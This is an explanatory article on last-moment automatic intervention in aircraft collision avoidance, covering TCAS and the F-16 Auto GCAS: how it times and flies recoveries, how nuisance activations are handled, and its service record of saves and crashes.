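# Last-moment automatic intervention in aircraft collision avoidance

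## What last-moment intervention means in aviation

Last-moment intervention is a way of designing safety equipment in which a machine stays passive until a human could hardly prevent the harm, and then commands or performs the escape. In aviation the harm is a collision with another aircraft or the ground. The best-known examples are the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline crews how to avoid another aircraft; ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed it; and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies a fighter away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. All of them leave the pilot in charge for almost all of every flight.

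*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review from Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, suggests that these systems can serve as case studies for other safety-critical technology. AI agents are one candidate, since someone might well propose the rule "act only when the human no longer can" for them. Aviation has decades of experience with that rule, including some fatal accidents.

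### The layers before the last one

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers, which are strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Strategic conflict management happens mostly before takeoff. Planners lay out airspace and routes so that streams of traffic rarely meet at the same height; eastbound aircraft, for instance, fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. In separation provision, air traffic controllers follow the traffic and instruct crews to turn, climb or hold. Around an airfield with no control tower, pilots look out of the window and keep clear of each other themselves, a practice called "see and avoid". Collision avoidance is for cases where the first two layers have failed. Katz and colleagues put most of its activity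 in the final minute before an impact.

The last layer is useful only if it does not repeat the mistakes of the other layers. TCAS therefore tracks other aircraft with its own radio interrogations and advises the crew directly, so a controller's misjudgement of two flight paths cannot affect its advice.

With these layers working together, mid-air collisions are extremely rare. Katz and colleagues put the present rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. At today's roughly 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every eight or nine years. They count TCAS, the last layer, as an important contributor, but radar, procedures and training also improved over the same decades, so TCAS does not account for the whole fall.

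Aircraft also need protection from hitting the ground, but the safeguards are weaker. Minimum altitudes keep flights above the hills, pilots watch the terrain and their instruments, and many aircraft carry a terrain awareness and warning system, which sounds an alarm when the path ahead runs too close to the surface. Pilots still accidentally fly working aircraft into the ground, which is known as controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). It continues to kill people in private flying, even in aircraft with warning systems.

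### Warn, command, take control

A last layer can warn the crew, command a manoeuvre, or take control of the aircraft. A TCAS traffic alert (TA) warns the crew that another aircraft is near and helps them spot it, but does not instruct them to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs the pilot to act, for example to stop climbing or to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Auto GCAS takes control of the aircraft.

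Warnings, commands and automatic control differ in how much they leave to the pilot. After a warning, the pilot still has to find the threat, choose an escape and fly it. After a command, the pilot no longer has to choose, but still has to hear the instruction, believe it and move the controls, for which TCAS allows five seconds. Once the machine has control, the pilot need not do anything, which matters because pilots are often less able to respond by then. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a roadmap sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for bringing the technology to light aircraft, lists the conditions that such a system has to cope with: attention fixed on the wrong thing, overload, disorientation, and incapacitation, where a louder alarm would not help. *Automatic Ground Collision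 Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, from the developers of the fighter system, similarly states that any further large cut in accident rates would require equipment that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

LeClair and colleagues divide an automatic recovery into four phases. First, the software predicts where the aircraft could go and detects terrain in the way. Second, it alerts the pilot that it is about to act. Third, it engages the autopilot in an avoidance mode and climbs or turns away. Fourth, when the threat has passed, it ends the manoeuvre and announces who or what is now flying the aircraft.

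Mistakes become more serious along the same progression. A false warning makes the pilot glance out of the window, a false command causes a needless climb or descent, and a false takeover may point the aircraft somewhere dangerous. LeClair and colleagues therefore insist that the pilot must be able to disconnect the system at once. This is sensible, but it relies on the pilot to guard against the system's faults, when the system exists to cover for the pilot's own failures.

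### Available reaction time

To say that a system acts at the last moment, one needs a measure of how late it is. Available reaction time is the number of seconds left before even the best recovery manoeuvre would come too late. For an aircraft in a steady dive with its wings level, it comes to roughly

$$t \approx \frac{h - h_{\text{rec}}}{V \sin \gamma}$$

where $h$ is the height above the ground, $h_{\text{rec}}$ the height that the aircraft will lose while pulling out, $V$ its speed and $\gamma$ the angle of the dive. Suppose that it is diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, so that it loses 400 feet of height every second. If it is now at 3,000 feet and a hard pull-up costs 1,000 feet, the pilot has five seconds in which to begin. If the aircraft can only manage a gentle pull-up that costs 2,600 feet, the pilot has one second, from exactly the same position. The number depends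 on the escape as much as on the danger.

The measure comes from flight testing. Gray (2016), in *Time Safety Margin*, a handbook for US Air Force test teams, traces it to trials of an F-16 ground collision system in the mid-1990s, where the crews had to dive at the ground and trust the software to pull up. Gray worked out a close relative, the time safety margin, after an F-22 crashed in 2009 during a supersonic dive and killed its test pilot, David Cooley. Highly experienced colleagues were surprised to learn how much height such a dive consumes: about 13,000 feet to recover from a vertical dive at 1.6 times the speed of sound, even while pulling 9 g. (Strictly, the margin is a figure calculated when planning a manoeuvre, and available reaction time is what the pilot really has in the air. LeClair and colleagues use the terms interchangeably.)

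Seconds are a better measure of margin than feet because the same height can leave very different amounts of time. A floor of 1,000 feet gives about half a second in a vertical dive at twice the speed of sound, and about 20 seconds in a shallow dive at 150 knots. While a dive is steepening, each second of delay uses up more than one second of margin. Small errors near the ground can reduce the margin even more. In one of Gray's examples, a fighter in a 5-degree dive has eight seconds of margin, and making the dive 10 degrees steeper cuts that to 1.4 seconds.

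The Air Force assigned risk levels to these numbers. The third column below gives the original 2009 requirements, as Gray reports them. The last column comes from the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2FTV3_96TWSUP* (2022), a later edition of its flight-test manual.

| Time left | Typical flying | Original scale | Later manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s or more | Instrument descents, aerobatics above 5,000 feet | Routine | Low risk |
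| 4 to 8 s | Diving weapons deliveries, practice engine-out landings | Low risk, with extra planning and training | Low risk |
| 2.5 to 4 s | Aggressive weapons deliveries | Medium risk; a second source backs up the pilot's decision to recover | Low to medium risk |
| 1.5 to 2.5 s | Low-angle strafing, airshow manoeuvres | High risk; a further backup | Medium to high risk |
| Under 1.5 s | The most extreme strafing and airshow flying | High risk; only with a fully tested automatic recovery system | High risk; human backup no longer counts as a safeguard |

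The bottom row is where the Air Force stopped relying on people. At one stage the command responsible for testing changed the row's entry to "Not Authorized", so a team needed a waiver for it. The later manual permits an automatic recovery system but still calls for a display that counts down to the recovery for the pilot.

Gray acknowledges that the scale's risk levels rest on human reaction time and the judgement of the people who drew them up, with no statistical analysis, so they should not be read as probabilities. When he later tried to fit probabilities to the bands, using assumptions he admitted were rough, the result was paradoxical because the riskier band seemed to allow sloppier planning than the safer one. An informal trial provides a little supporting evidence for the scale. Qualified fighter pilots flying weapons deliveries in a T-38 jet trainer were uncomfortable with four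 seconds of margin, and none went below three without recovering earlier than planned. The scale remains in use, and Demsher (2025), in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, still lists the time safety margin as an accepted measure but tells reviewers not to rely on the number alone.

The scale also describes test crews, who have rehearsed the dive, know when the recovery is due and are waiting for it. LeClair and colleagues warn that the figures do not apply directly to ordinary pilots, who need more time.

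### Needless, faulty and harmful interventions

An intervention is warranted if it clears a real threat when the pilot would have needed unusual skill or a violent manoeuvre to do so by hand. LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwarranted intervention. A nuisance activation occurs when the system works as designed but the situation does not call for intervention. For example, it may come earlier than the pilot would like, for reasons predictable to anyone who knows the design. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as bad sensor data or a mistake in the terrain map, and the pilot may see no reason for it.

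Nuisance and erroneous activations differ in danger as well as cause. A nuisance activation is by definition harmless if the pilot lets it run its course. An erroneous one may need prompt correction, which is easy enough on a clear day, when the pilot can see that there is no mountain ahead. In cloud, the pilot has to work out from other instruments whether the system has made an error, while the aircraft is already manoeuvring. At worst, the safety system causes a collision where there was no danger before, which is known as an induced collision.

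The usual way to add all this up is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collision risk with the system}}{\text{collision risk without it}}$$

The system helps if the risk ratio is below one, makes no difference if it is exactly one, and causes more collisions than it prevents if it is above one. (LeClair and colleagues invert the fraction in one sentence, but their equation has it this way round.) The numerator counts collisions outside the system's reach, collisions it tries and fails to prevent, and collisions it induces. For example, a fleet might suffer 100 collisions without the system. If 20 of these are beyond the system's reach, it fails to prevent 5 more, and it causes 1 new one, the risk ratio is 26/100, or 0.26.

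A single ratio is convenient, but it treats all collisions alike, which regulators do not. A system that prevented 50 collisions and caused 10 would score a respectable 0.6. LeClair and colleagues consider causing a crash "philosophically" and legally different from failing to rescue an aircraft already in trouble, and they want a lower permitted rate for crashes the system causes. The ratio is also hard to measure. Collisions are so rare, and faults in complex software so hard to provoke on purpose, that flight tests alone are not enough, and engineers have to estimate the ratio from very large numbers of randomly varied simulations.

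### Why not act earlier?

An escape is more likely to succeed if the system acts earlier, because the aircraft has more height to spare, the manoeuvre can be gentler, and errors in the map or sensors matter less. But much normal flying briefly looks like the start of an accident. A pilot flying low towards a ridge usually means to climb over it. A system that intervenes ten seconds before a predicted collision will interrupt many such pilots, but it will interrupt few if it waits until two seconds before. Because real collisions are so rare, nearly all the extra interventions from acting earlier will be unnecessary.

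Pilots do not put up with needless interventions, even for the sake of safety. LeClair and colleagues cite the accident record of private flying as evidence that crash-avoidance equipment prone to false alarms does not work, because operators often ignore it or switch it off. A system that is switched off has a risk ratio of exactly one, however well it did in simulation. TCAS has had a similar problem as traffic has grown, especially near busy airports, where some pilots are keeping apart by eye and get alerts about aircraft they can already see. In a research project for the FAA on light aircraft, the software protected very strongly against hitting the ground but still needed tuning because of its nuisance activations.

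Waiting can also improve the decision. When another aircraft is approaching at almost the same height, it may be unclear whether it will pass above or below, and an early instruction to climb could be wrong. Katz and colleagues show that the mathematically best policy in such a case is to wait until the other aircraft's path is clearer. If the wait is too long, however, no manoeuvre will help.

How late a system can intervene depends largely on how hard it can manoeuvre the aircraft. A fighter can pull up violently, so its system can wait until very late. Autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2 g, so they must act earlier, which causes more nuisance activations. In a small campaign of 53 flights, LeClair and colleagues found that having several escape paths partly compensates for the weaker manoeuvres, because the software need not act while any one path is still open.

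By their standard, a system should step in only when an average pilot with the same seconds left would be no more likely to save the aircraft. This seems right as a principle, but the software works from the aircraft's path and the terrain, and a pilot who is about to pull up can produce the same path as one who has passed out. Designers therefore have to pick the number of seconds left at which the pilot is presumed unable to save the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues judge, from limited flight testing, that anything from four to ten seconds is acceptable for an unaware and disoriented civilian pilot.

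## How the F-16's automatic ground collision system decides and recovers

The US Air Force tried for years to prevent F-16 ground collisions by warning pilots before it let software take control. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems. One sounded an alarm when the aircraft sank below a height the pilot had chosen. A later one compared the flight path with a digital terrain map and signalled the pilot to pull up. The crash rate per flight hour did not change throughout this period. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that 34 F-16s were flown into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

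According to Burns, some pilots were unable to respond to warnings, and the warnings often came so early that other pilots ignored them or turned the equipment off. Automatic control solves only the first problem, so the designers also had to work out how long the system could wait before taking control.

Warnings may still be useful despite the F-16's record. The US Navy saw a statistically significant fall in ground collisions after it gave its F/A-18s a terrain warning system that gave fewer alarms. The system predicts two escape paths, a wings-level pull-up and a pull-up at the current angle of bank, and stays silent while either is clear (Trombetta, 2016, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Air Force Institute of Technology thesis). The Navy also considered automating the escape, but decided that it could not justify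 the cost because the warnings were already working so well.

### Three requirements, in order

Skoog, the NASA engineer who managed the test project, ranks the system's three requirements in the briefing *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009). The first is to do no harm, which means moving the aircraft only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse. The second is to avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and the third is to prevent collisions.

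This order makes sense because the software runs throughout nearly every flight, and almost none of those flights would have hit the ground without it. It therefore has far more opportunities to cause trouble than to prevent a crash.

The ranking settles some design choices. If the navigation data become unreliable while the aircraft is low, the F-16 system goes into standby, and the pilot loses its protection until the data recover. A designer who put preventing collisions first would probably add a thicker safety margin and pull up earlier. The ranking also affects flight through canyons. In early flight tests, the software treated canyon walls as ground ahead, so pilots flying along the canyon floor could not fly as low as they wanted. The engineers added a check for deliberate low flying, which narrows the strip of terrain that the software examines. This reduced both the nuisance activations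 and the protection against hitting the ground.

The software cannot detect some harms. Its map contains no other aircraft, so a pull-up could cause a mid-air collision, as Air Force Magazine points out. Burns's laboratory later developed a combined system to address this risk.

### From the map to the trigger

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, a grid of points about 90 metres apart based on a radar survey that the Space Shuttle made in February 2000. Over forests and cities, the radar often measured treetops and roofs, which suits this purpose because the error keeps the aircraft higher. Trombetta quotes a NASA finding that older maps contained vertical errors of hundreds of feet, and in some cases over a thousand. A false cliff in the map could make the aircraft pull up violently over flat ground.

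In flight, the software repeats the same cycle about 12 times a second:

1. It works out where the aircraft is and how it is moving, from satellite positioning and from the inertial navigation system, which tracks motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers.
2. It scans the stored map in a fan shape ahead of the aircraft. It sorts the points into bins by distance and keeps only the highest point in each bin, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile of height against distance.
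3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
4. It compares that path with the profile. If the path clears the terrain with some margin, the cycle starts again. If not, the recovery begins.

The flattening in step 2 makes the comparison fast, and it mostly errs on the safe side, because the system treats a hill slightly to the left as if it were straight ahead. It also caused the trouble with canyon walls.

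Step 3, the central part of the design, checks whether the escape would still work, rather than whether the aircraft would crash on its present course. A fighter pointing straight at a mountain 20 seconds away does not trigger the system, because it still has plenty of time to pull up. Skoog divides the predicted path into a short delay while the aircraft continues as before, the roll and pull-up, and then a straight climb. The prediction must be accurate because any error changes when the system triggers. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reporter's account of a flight in the 1998 prototype, describes a real-time onboard simulation of the aircraft that accounts for fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computers' processing delays.

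*Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, an Air Force patent (Bice, Howard and Skoog, 1990), already described a system that calculated how much height the aircraft would lose in a recovery from its current state and set the trigger altitude accordingly. The F-22 has a much simpler version that keeps the automatic recovery but replaces the terrain scan with a preset altitude, so it gives no protection from a mountain that rises above that altitude.

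### Taking control and giving it back

An alert pilot gets some notice. In the 1998 prototype, two chevrons appeared on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, about five seconds before a recovery. They moved towards each other as time ran out. When their points met, an X flashed and a voice called "Fly-up!" (The test pilot removed the chevrons for part of the low-level flying, to avoid the distraction.)

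The recovery is violent. If the aircraft is upside down with its nose below the horizon, the autopilot first pushes the nose away from the ground at minus 1 g, which throws the pilot up against the straps. It rolls towards wings level at 180 degrees per second. At some point after passing 90 degrees of bank, it starts to pull, adding about 4 g each second until it reaches 5 g. If the aircraft is too slow for 5 g, the autopilot pulls as hard as the wings allow. During one manoeuvre on the reporter's flight, a data cartridge larger than a videotape smashed through the cover of its storage case and hit the canopy. The test director expected pilots to bang their heads too, but saw no reason to make the roll gentler, because the system's only purpose was to prevent a crash.

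Once the flight path points above the terrain, the autopilot disengages and the voice announces "You got it!" If the aircraft is too slow to climb properly, the voice also calls for power. An unconscious pilot cannot add power, so recoveries at low speed are less reliable.

Pilots insisted on the final say over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. But flight tests showed that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude from an override of just 0.3 seconds, and that even a slight input in the wrong direction sent it through the protected floor. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw (the sideways swing of the nose) during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limit of the wings, or could end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. According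 to Air Force Magazine, pilots of the version now in service can still pull harder than 5 g and can disable the system.

This seems a good compromise, because once the aircraft is upright, pulling harder can only help, whereas a disoriented pilot who rolls the wrong way may undo the recovery. A pilot who is sure the system has made a mistake can still stop it, but only by switching it off and taking over completely.

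The system checks its data before it decides or acts. Skoog's diagram of the system shows one integrity check on the decision to request a recovery and another on its execution by the flight controls, so the second check can still stop a bad request. The 1998 prototype also compared the ground heights measured by its radar altimeter with those in the map to confirm the aircraft's position. When the aircraft flew inverted and the altimeter could not detect the ground, the software relied on the inertial system instead.

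The prototype also went into standby whenever the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected the alternate flap setting. Standby with the gear down is hard to avoid because every landing is a deliberate descent to the ground, but it means the system cannot protect a pilot who becomes disoriented on final approach.

### The nuisance experiment

The software cannot distinguish an alert pilot from an unconscious one by the flight path alone, but there must be a point by which any alert pilot would have acted to avoid the ground. In 1997 the test team tried to find that point.

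Test pilots dived a modified F-16 toward the ground at various dive and bank angles, and began the recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. They squeezed a trigger, and the autopilot performed the same roll and pull-up that the collision system would use, so only the timing of the recovery varied. If a pilot had been comfortable, the next dive went lower. The pilots also rated their anxiety after each run. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the rating showed whether a pilot had started the recovery earlier or later than intended.

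A recovery stopped being a nuisance when about 1.5 seconds of available reaction time remained. The system has to decide between that point and the point where the best possible recovery would only just clear the ground, an interval Lyons and colleagues call the nuisance budget. Burns told Air Force Magazine that her team set the trigger between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds. The gap between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds keeps the software from interfering with pilots who tend to recover late. The time left after the trigger has to allow for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot.

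Pilots cared about the timing of the recovery, and they also wanted it to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre.

Test pilots in carefully planned dives are not typical, but they are useful here because they are bold and well prepared. If they have all acted by 1.5 seconds, an ordinary pilot who has done nothing by 0.8 seconds is very probably unaware of the danger. A harder case is a combat pilot who knowingly presses an attack lower than anyone would in a test. Lyons and colleagues also argue that the time limit is the same for all aircraft, because requiring an aggressive manoeuvre already accounts for differences in performance. One fighter is limited evidence for that claim, and LeClair and colleagues' range for disoriented civilian pilots begins at four seconds.

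Later flights tested whether the late trigger avoided needless recoveries. The 1998 prototype flew about 200 feet above desert hills at 520 to 560 knots without any. A further campaign ended in 2010 after 103 flights, about 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). On the campaign's last flight, an engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor, and there were again no needless recoveries.

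The crews approached the dangerous runs gradually. Skoog's plan for smooth terrain called for simulating every run first and starting with at least four seconds of available reaction time. On selected runs, the crew then reduced that time to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort limit. The team also flew examples of nine types of past F-16 crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such accidents.

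Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) say in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that academic work has paid less attention to needless recoveries. They propose a design based on control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe region.

### A dive in numbers

The height that a pull-up costs follows from simple mechanics. Let $n$ be the load factor, which is 5 in a 5 g pull, and assume that the speed $V$ stays constant. The dive angle $\gamma$ then shrinks at a rate of $g(n-\cos\gamma)/V$, while the aircraft loses height at $V\sin\gamma$. Dividing one by the other and adding up the loss until the aircraft is level gives

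$$h_{\text{rec}} = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 210 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. Before the pull-up, it descends 125 metres every second, so a system that triggers 0.5 seconds before the pull-up must begin will do so about 272 metres above the ground (210 + 62). An alert pilot's limit of 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 397 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other dives at the same speed.

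| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull-up | Height at 0.5 s (trigger) | Height at 1.5 s (pilot's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 46 m | 89 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 272 m | 397 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 859 m | 1,075 m |
| 90° | 1,422 m | 1,547 m | 1,797 m |

These figures leave out the roll and the time the pull takes to build up. At 4 g per second the build-up lasts about a second, which adds roughly 60 metres in the 30-degree dive. The real software includes both in its prediction, so all the heights rise by the same amount and the pilot's limit stays 125 metres above the trigger.

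The 1.5-second limit must be available reaction time, although Burns described it as 1.5 seconds from the ground and the account of the 1998 flight puts it much the same way. An aircraft 1.5 seconds from the ground in the 30-degree dive would be at a height of 187 metres, too low for a 5 g pull-up to succeed.

The margin for error is small in shallow dives. At 10 degrees, the aircraft descends only 22 metres in half a second. Trombetta reports that the Shuttle map has a vertical accuracy of about nine metres, which takes up a good part of that margin. The errors in the older maps would have exceeded it.

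In 1995, an undetected fault made an automated bombing system on the test F-16 begin a 5 g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. The collision system took over at 420 feet, with the aircraft banked at 115 degrees in a 13-degree dive, and levelled it out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the software did. Engineers later calculated that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet, 185 feet more than it had left.

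### Aircraft that cannot pull hard

A single escape manoeuvre suits the F-16 because, unlike transports and bombers, it can climb over almost anything. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 800 metres of altitude in a 2 g pull-up, nearly four times as much as in a 5 g one.

Rising ground is an even bigger problem. If a loaded transport is flying at 120 m/s towards a ridge 600 metres above it and can climb at 5 degrees, it must start climbing almost 7 kilometres away, 57 seconds before reaching the ridge, to clear it. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs only 2 g and has a radius of about 850 metres, so the same aircraft could turn away when the ridge was seven seconds ahead, plus the time needed to roll. Software that could only climb would have to take over nearly a minute early, when the crew might be planning to follow the valley round a bend.

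The solution is to predict several escape paths at once and wait as long as at least one would still avoid the ground. NASA tried this on a small drone in 2012, using a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Of 52 valid recoveries, 50 were turns. The system had no nuisance activations with all three paths available, but it had several highly disruptive ones when the team disabled the turns.

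Trombetta adapted the method for large aircraft in a project called Have ESCAPE. The software checked either three or five possible escape paths. It waited until it predicted a collision on every path, allowing a safety margin of time, and then flew the one with the longest time left before impact. The test team flew it on a Learjet against mountains that existed only in the digital map, and compared its choices with escape paths optimised by a slower program. Trombetta concluded that three paths are enough if all three include a climb. The tests also exposed some weaknesses, and Trombetta recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the escape and control the angle of climb more precisely.

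A follow-up project used five paths and recalculated them up to 12.5 times a second, with a 200-foot buffer above the terrain. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, reports that the 30-second predictions were less accurate than the project's standard required. Even so, at the fastest refresh rate the Learjet cleared the terrain in every case tested, and the system did not tend to activate unnecessarily. Frequent recalculation probably helped, since errors that build up over a 30-second prediction matter less when that prediction is replaced within a tenth of a second.

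## The F-16 system in service: saves, losses and pilots' trust

The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in September 2014. Two months later the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive, its first rescue outside testing. It rescued another pilot less than two months after that, during a training flight over the Mediterranean. According to Air Force Magazine, the second pilot wrote to thank the developers and mentioned knowing two F-16 pilots who had just died in aircraft that did not yet have the system.

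The official count of pilots saved was four by August 2016. After a rescue in July 2020, it was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, gives the latest figure of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, all F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli arm cited that figure as a minimum in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would buy the system for its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

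The count has therefore risen by only two aircraft since mid-2020. At the earlier pace it would have risen by about 11, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the public figure is out of date, or F-16 pilots now get into this kind of trouble less often.

### What counts as a save

None of these counts comes with a definition of a save, but the term seems to mean that the system took over and the Air Force later concluded that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. The physics supports such a conclusion, because the system waits until the pilot has less than a second left to react. It is harder to know what the pilot would have done in that second. The first pilot saved was conscious, joined in the recovery and pulled 7 g. Air Force Magazine reports that the aircraft levelled out at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have managed alone,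 although the same article quotes the programme manager, Amy Burns, as saying just over 500 feet. A pilot alert enough to do that may have been about to pull up anyway.

The best-documented save happened on 5 May 2016. A trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising air combat with the Arizona Air National Guard against an instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, in a second F-16. Ocho rolled, pulled hard and blacked out. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Ocho did not first notice the narrowing vision that usually warns pilots under high g.

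According to *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016), Ocho blacked out at 17,000 feet with the afterburner on. After 22 seconds the nose was almost 50 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was going supersonic. O'Sullivan called "recover" as it passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots, and again two seconds later, at 10,800 feet and 613 knots in a 55-degree dive. Just under two seconds later, during a third call, Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Ocho woke to the sound of the calls, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. By then the system was rolling the aircraft upright.

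The system very probably did save Ocho, though a pilot might still have had a second or two in which to recover without it. The aircraft fell about 2,000 feet in the last two seconds before the takeover, so its speed along the dive was roughly 380 m/s. By the pull-up formula used earlier for the 30-degree dive, a 5 g recovery from there would take about 1,500 metres of height, and a 7 g recovery, like that of the first pilot saved, would take about 1,000 metres. The aircraft would fall the 500-metre difference in about a second and a half. So a pilot who woke at the right moment, rolled upright at once and pulled 7 g might just have cleared the ground. That is a lot to expect of someone who has been unconscious for most of half a minute, and pulling that hard could have caused another blackout.

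Two years later, a similar sequence ended in a fatal crash. On 4 April 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, flew upside down for 22 seconds, reached minus 2 g, and then pulled 8.56 g in a descending half-loop. Negative g lowers a person's tolerance of the positive g that follows, and the pilot lost consciousness for about five seconds. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot regained consciousness and was pulling back on the stick at 406 feet, about a second before impact. An F-16 needs 2,300 feet to recover at that dive angle.

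The aircraft was about 3,500 feet up when the pilot passed out, and it took nearly two seconds to fall to 2,300 feet. Auto GCAS would have had time to act. The aircraft was an F-16CM, one of the upgraded newer models that the Air Force had been equipping with Auto GCAS since 2014, but the investigators do not mention the system in their account of the flight or in their list of abbreviations. The team's routine includes passes at about 300 feet, which would be one reason to fly with the system off.

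### Testing the 98 percent claim

The Air Force Research Laboratory's figure of 98 percent for preventable ground collisions predates most of the system's service record. Lyons and colleagues describe it as a design figure, an upper estimate of the share of past accidents the system would have prevented.

Twelve saves are too few to confirm a 98 percent success rate. Suppose the system has faced exactly 12 would-be collisions and prevented all of them. If it prevents each one with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect record is $p^{12}$, which is above 5 percent for any $p$ greater than about 0.78. Even a system that failed in one case out of five would have about a 7 percent chance of the same record. Ruling out a success rate below 98 percent at the same 5 percent threshold would take about 150 saves in a row, since $0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$. If the Thunderbird pilot did have the system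 switched on, the record is 12 out of 13.

Crash rates per flight hour, before and after 2014, would be a better test. Burns used such rates to show that six successive warning systems had achieved nothing, but the published claims for Auto GCAS rest on counts of saves. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's newer F-16s, Blocks 40 and 50. The Air Force lost 34 F-16s to ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, nearly three a year, while the system has made 12 saves in 12 years, or one a year. Price may well be right, but if so, a smaller fleet, less flying or better training probably prevented some of the crashes too, unless some saves have not been announced.

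Sources disagree about the share of F-16 losses caused by ground collisions. The laboratory puts it at roughly half, while Lockheed Martin and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, put it at 26 percent, perhaps because they counted a different period or group of aircraft. Both attribute 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### Crashes with no protection

The clearest loss of an aircraft equipped with Auto GCAS occurred in 2023, when an F-16C crashed in a field in north-western South Korea after a partial power failure (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). The trouble began 11 seconds after takeoff. Less than 30 seconds later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot had lost Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which also supplies the horizon display. Investigators could not determine which component or wire was at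 fault.

Another F-16C crashed off South Korea that December. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to the failure of the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the pilot lost the main flight instruments in bad weather and ejected without serious injury. Auto GCAS takes its position and motion from satellite and inertial data, so the pilot could not have relied on it either.

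A pilot died in similar circumstances over Michigan in December 2020. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes a night flight on which the F-16's satellite receiver found no satellites. The pilot switched off the inertial system to realign it in the air. The full technical manual warned against doing this without satellite reception, but the short checklist in the cockpit omitted the warning. The head-up display then showed no horizon, and the pilot entered cloud, lost sight of the other aircraft in the formation and became disoriented. The aircraft hit the ground at over 600 knots, 12 seconds after the last radio call. The investigators examined only a ground avoidance advisory, so the aircraft was probably an older Block 30 F-16 without Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it goes into standby when its navigation data are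 unreliable.

These accidents are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats two safeguards. Losing the horizon display in cloud can easily disorient a pilot, and disorientation is one of the main dangers Auto GCAS is meant to handle. But the fault that removes the display can also cut off the system's data. Standby is still the right response under the designers' first rule, to do no harm. A remedy would require a separate source of attitude and position data.

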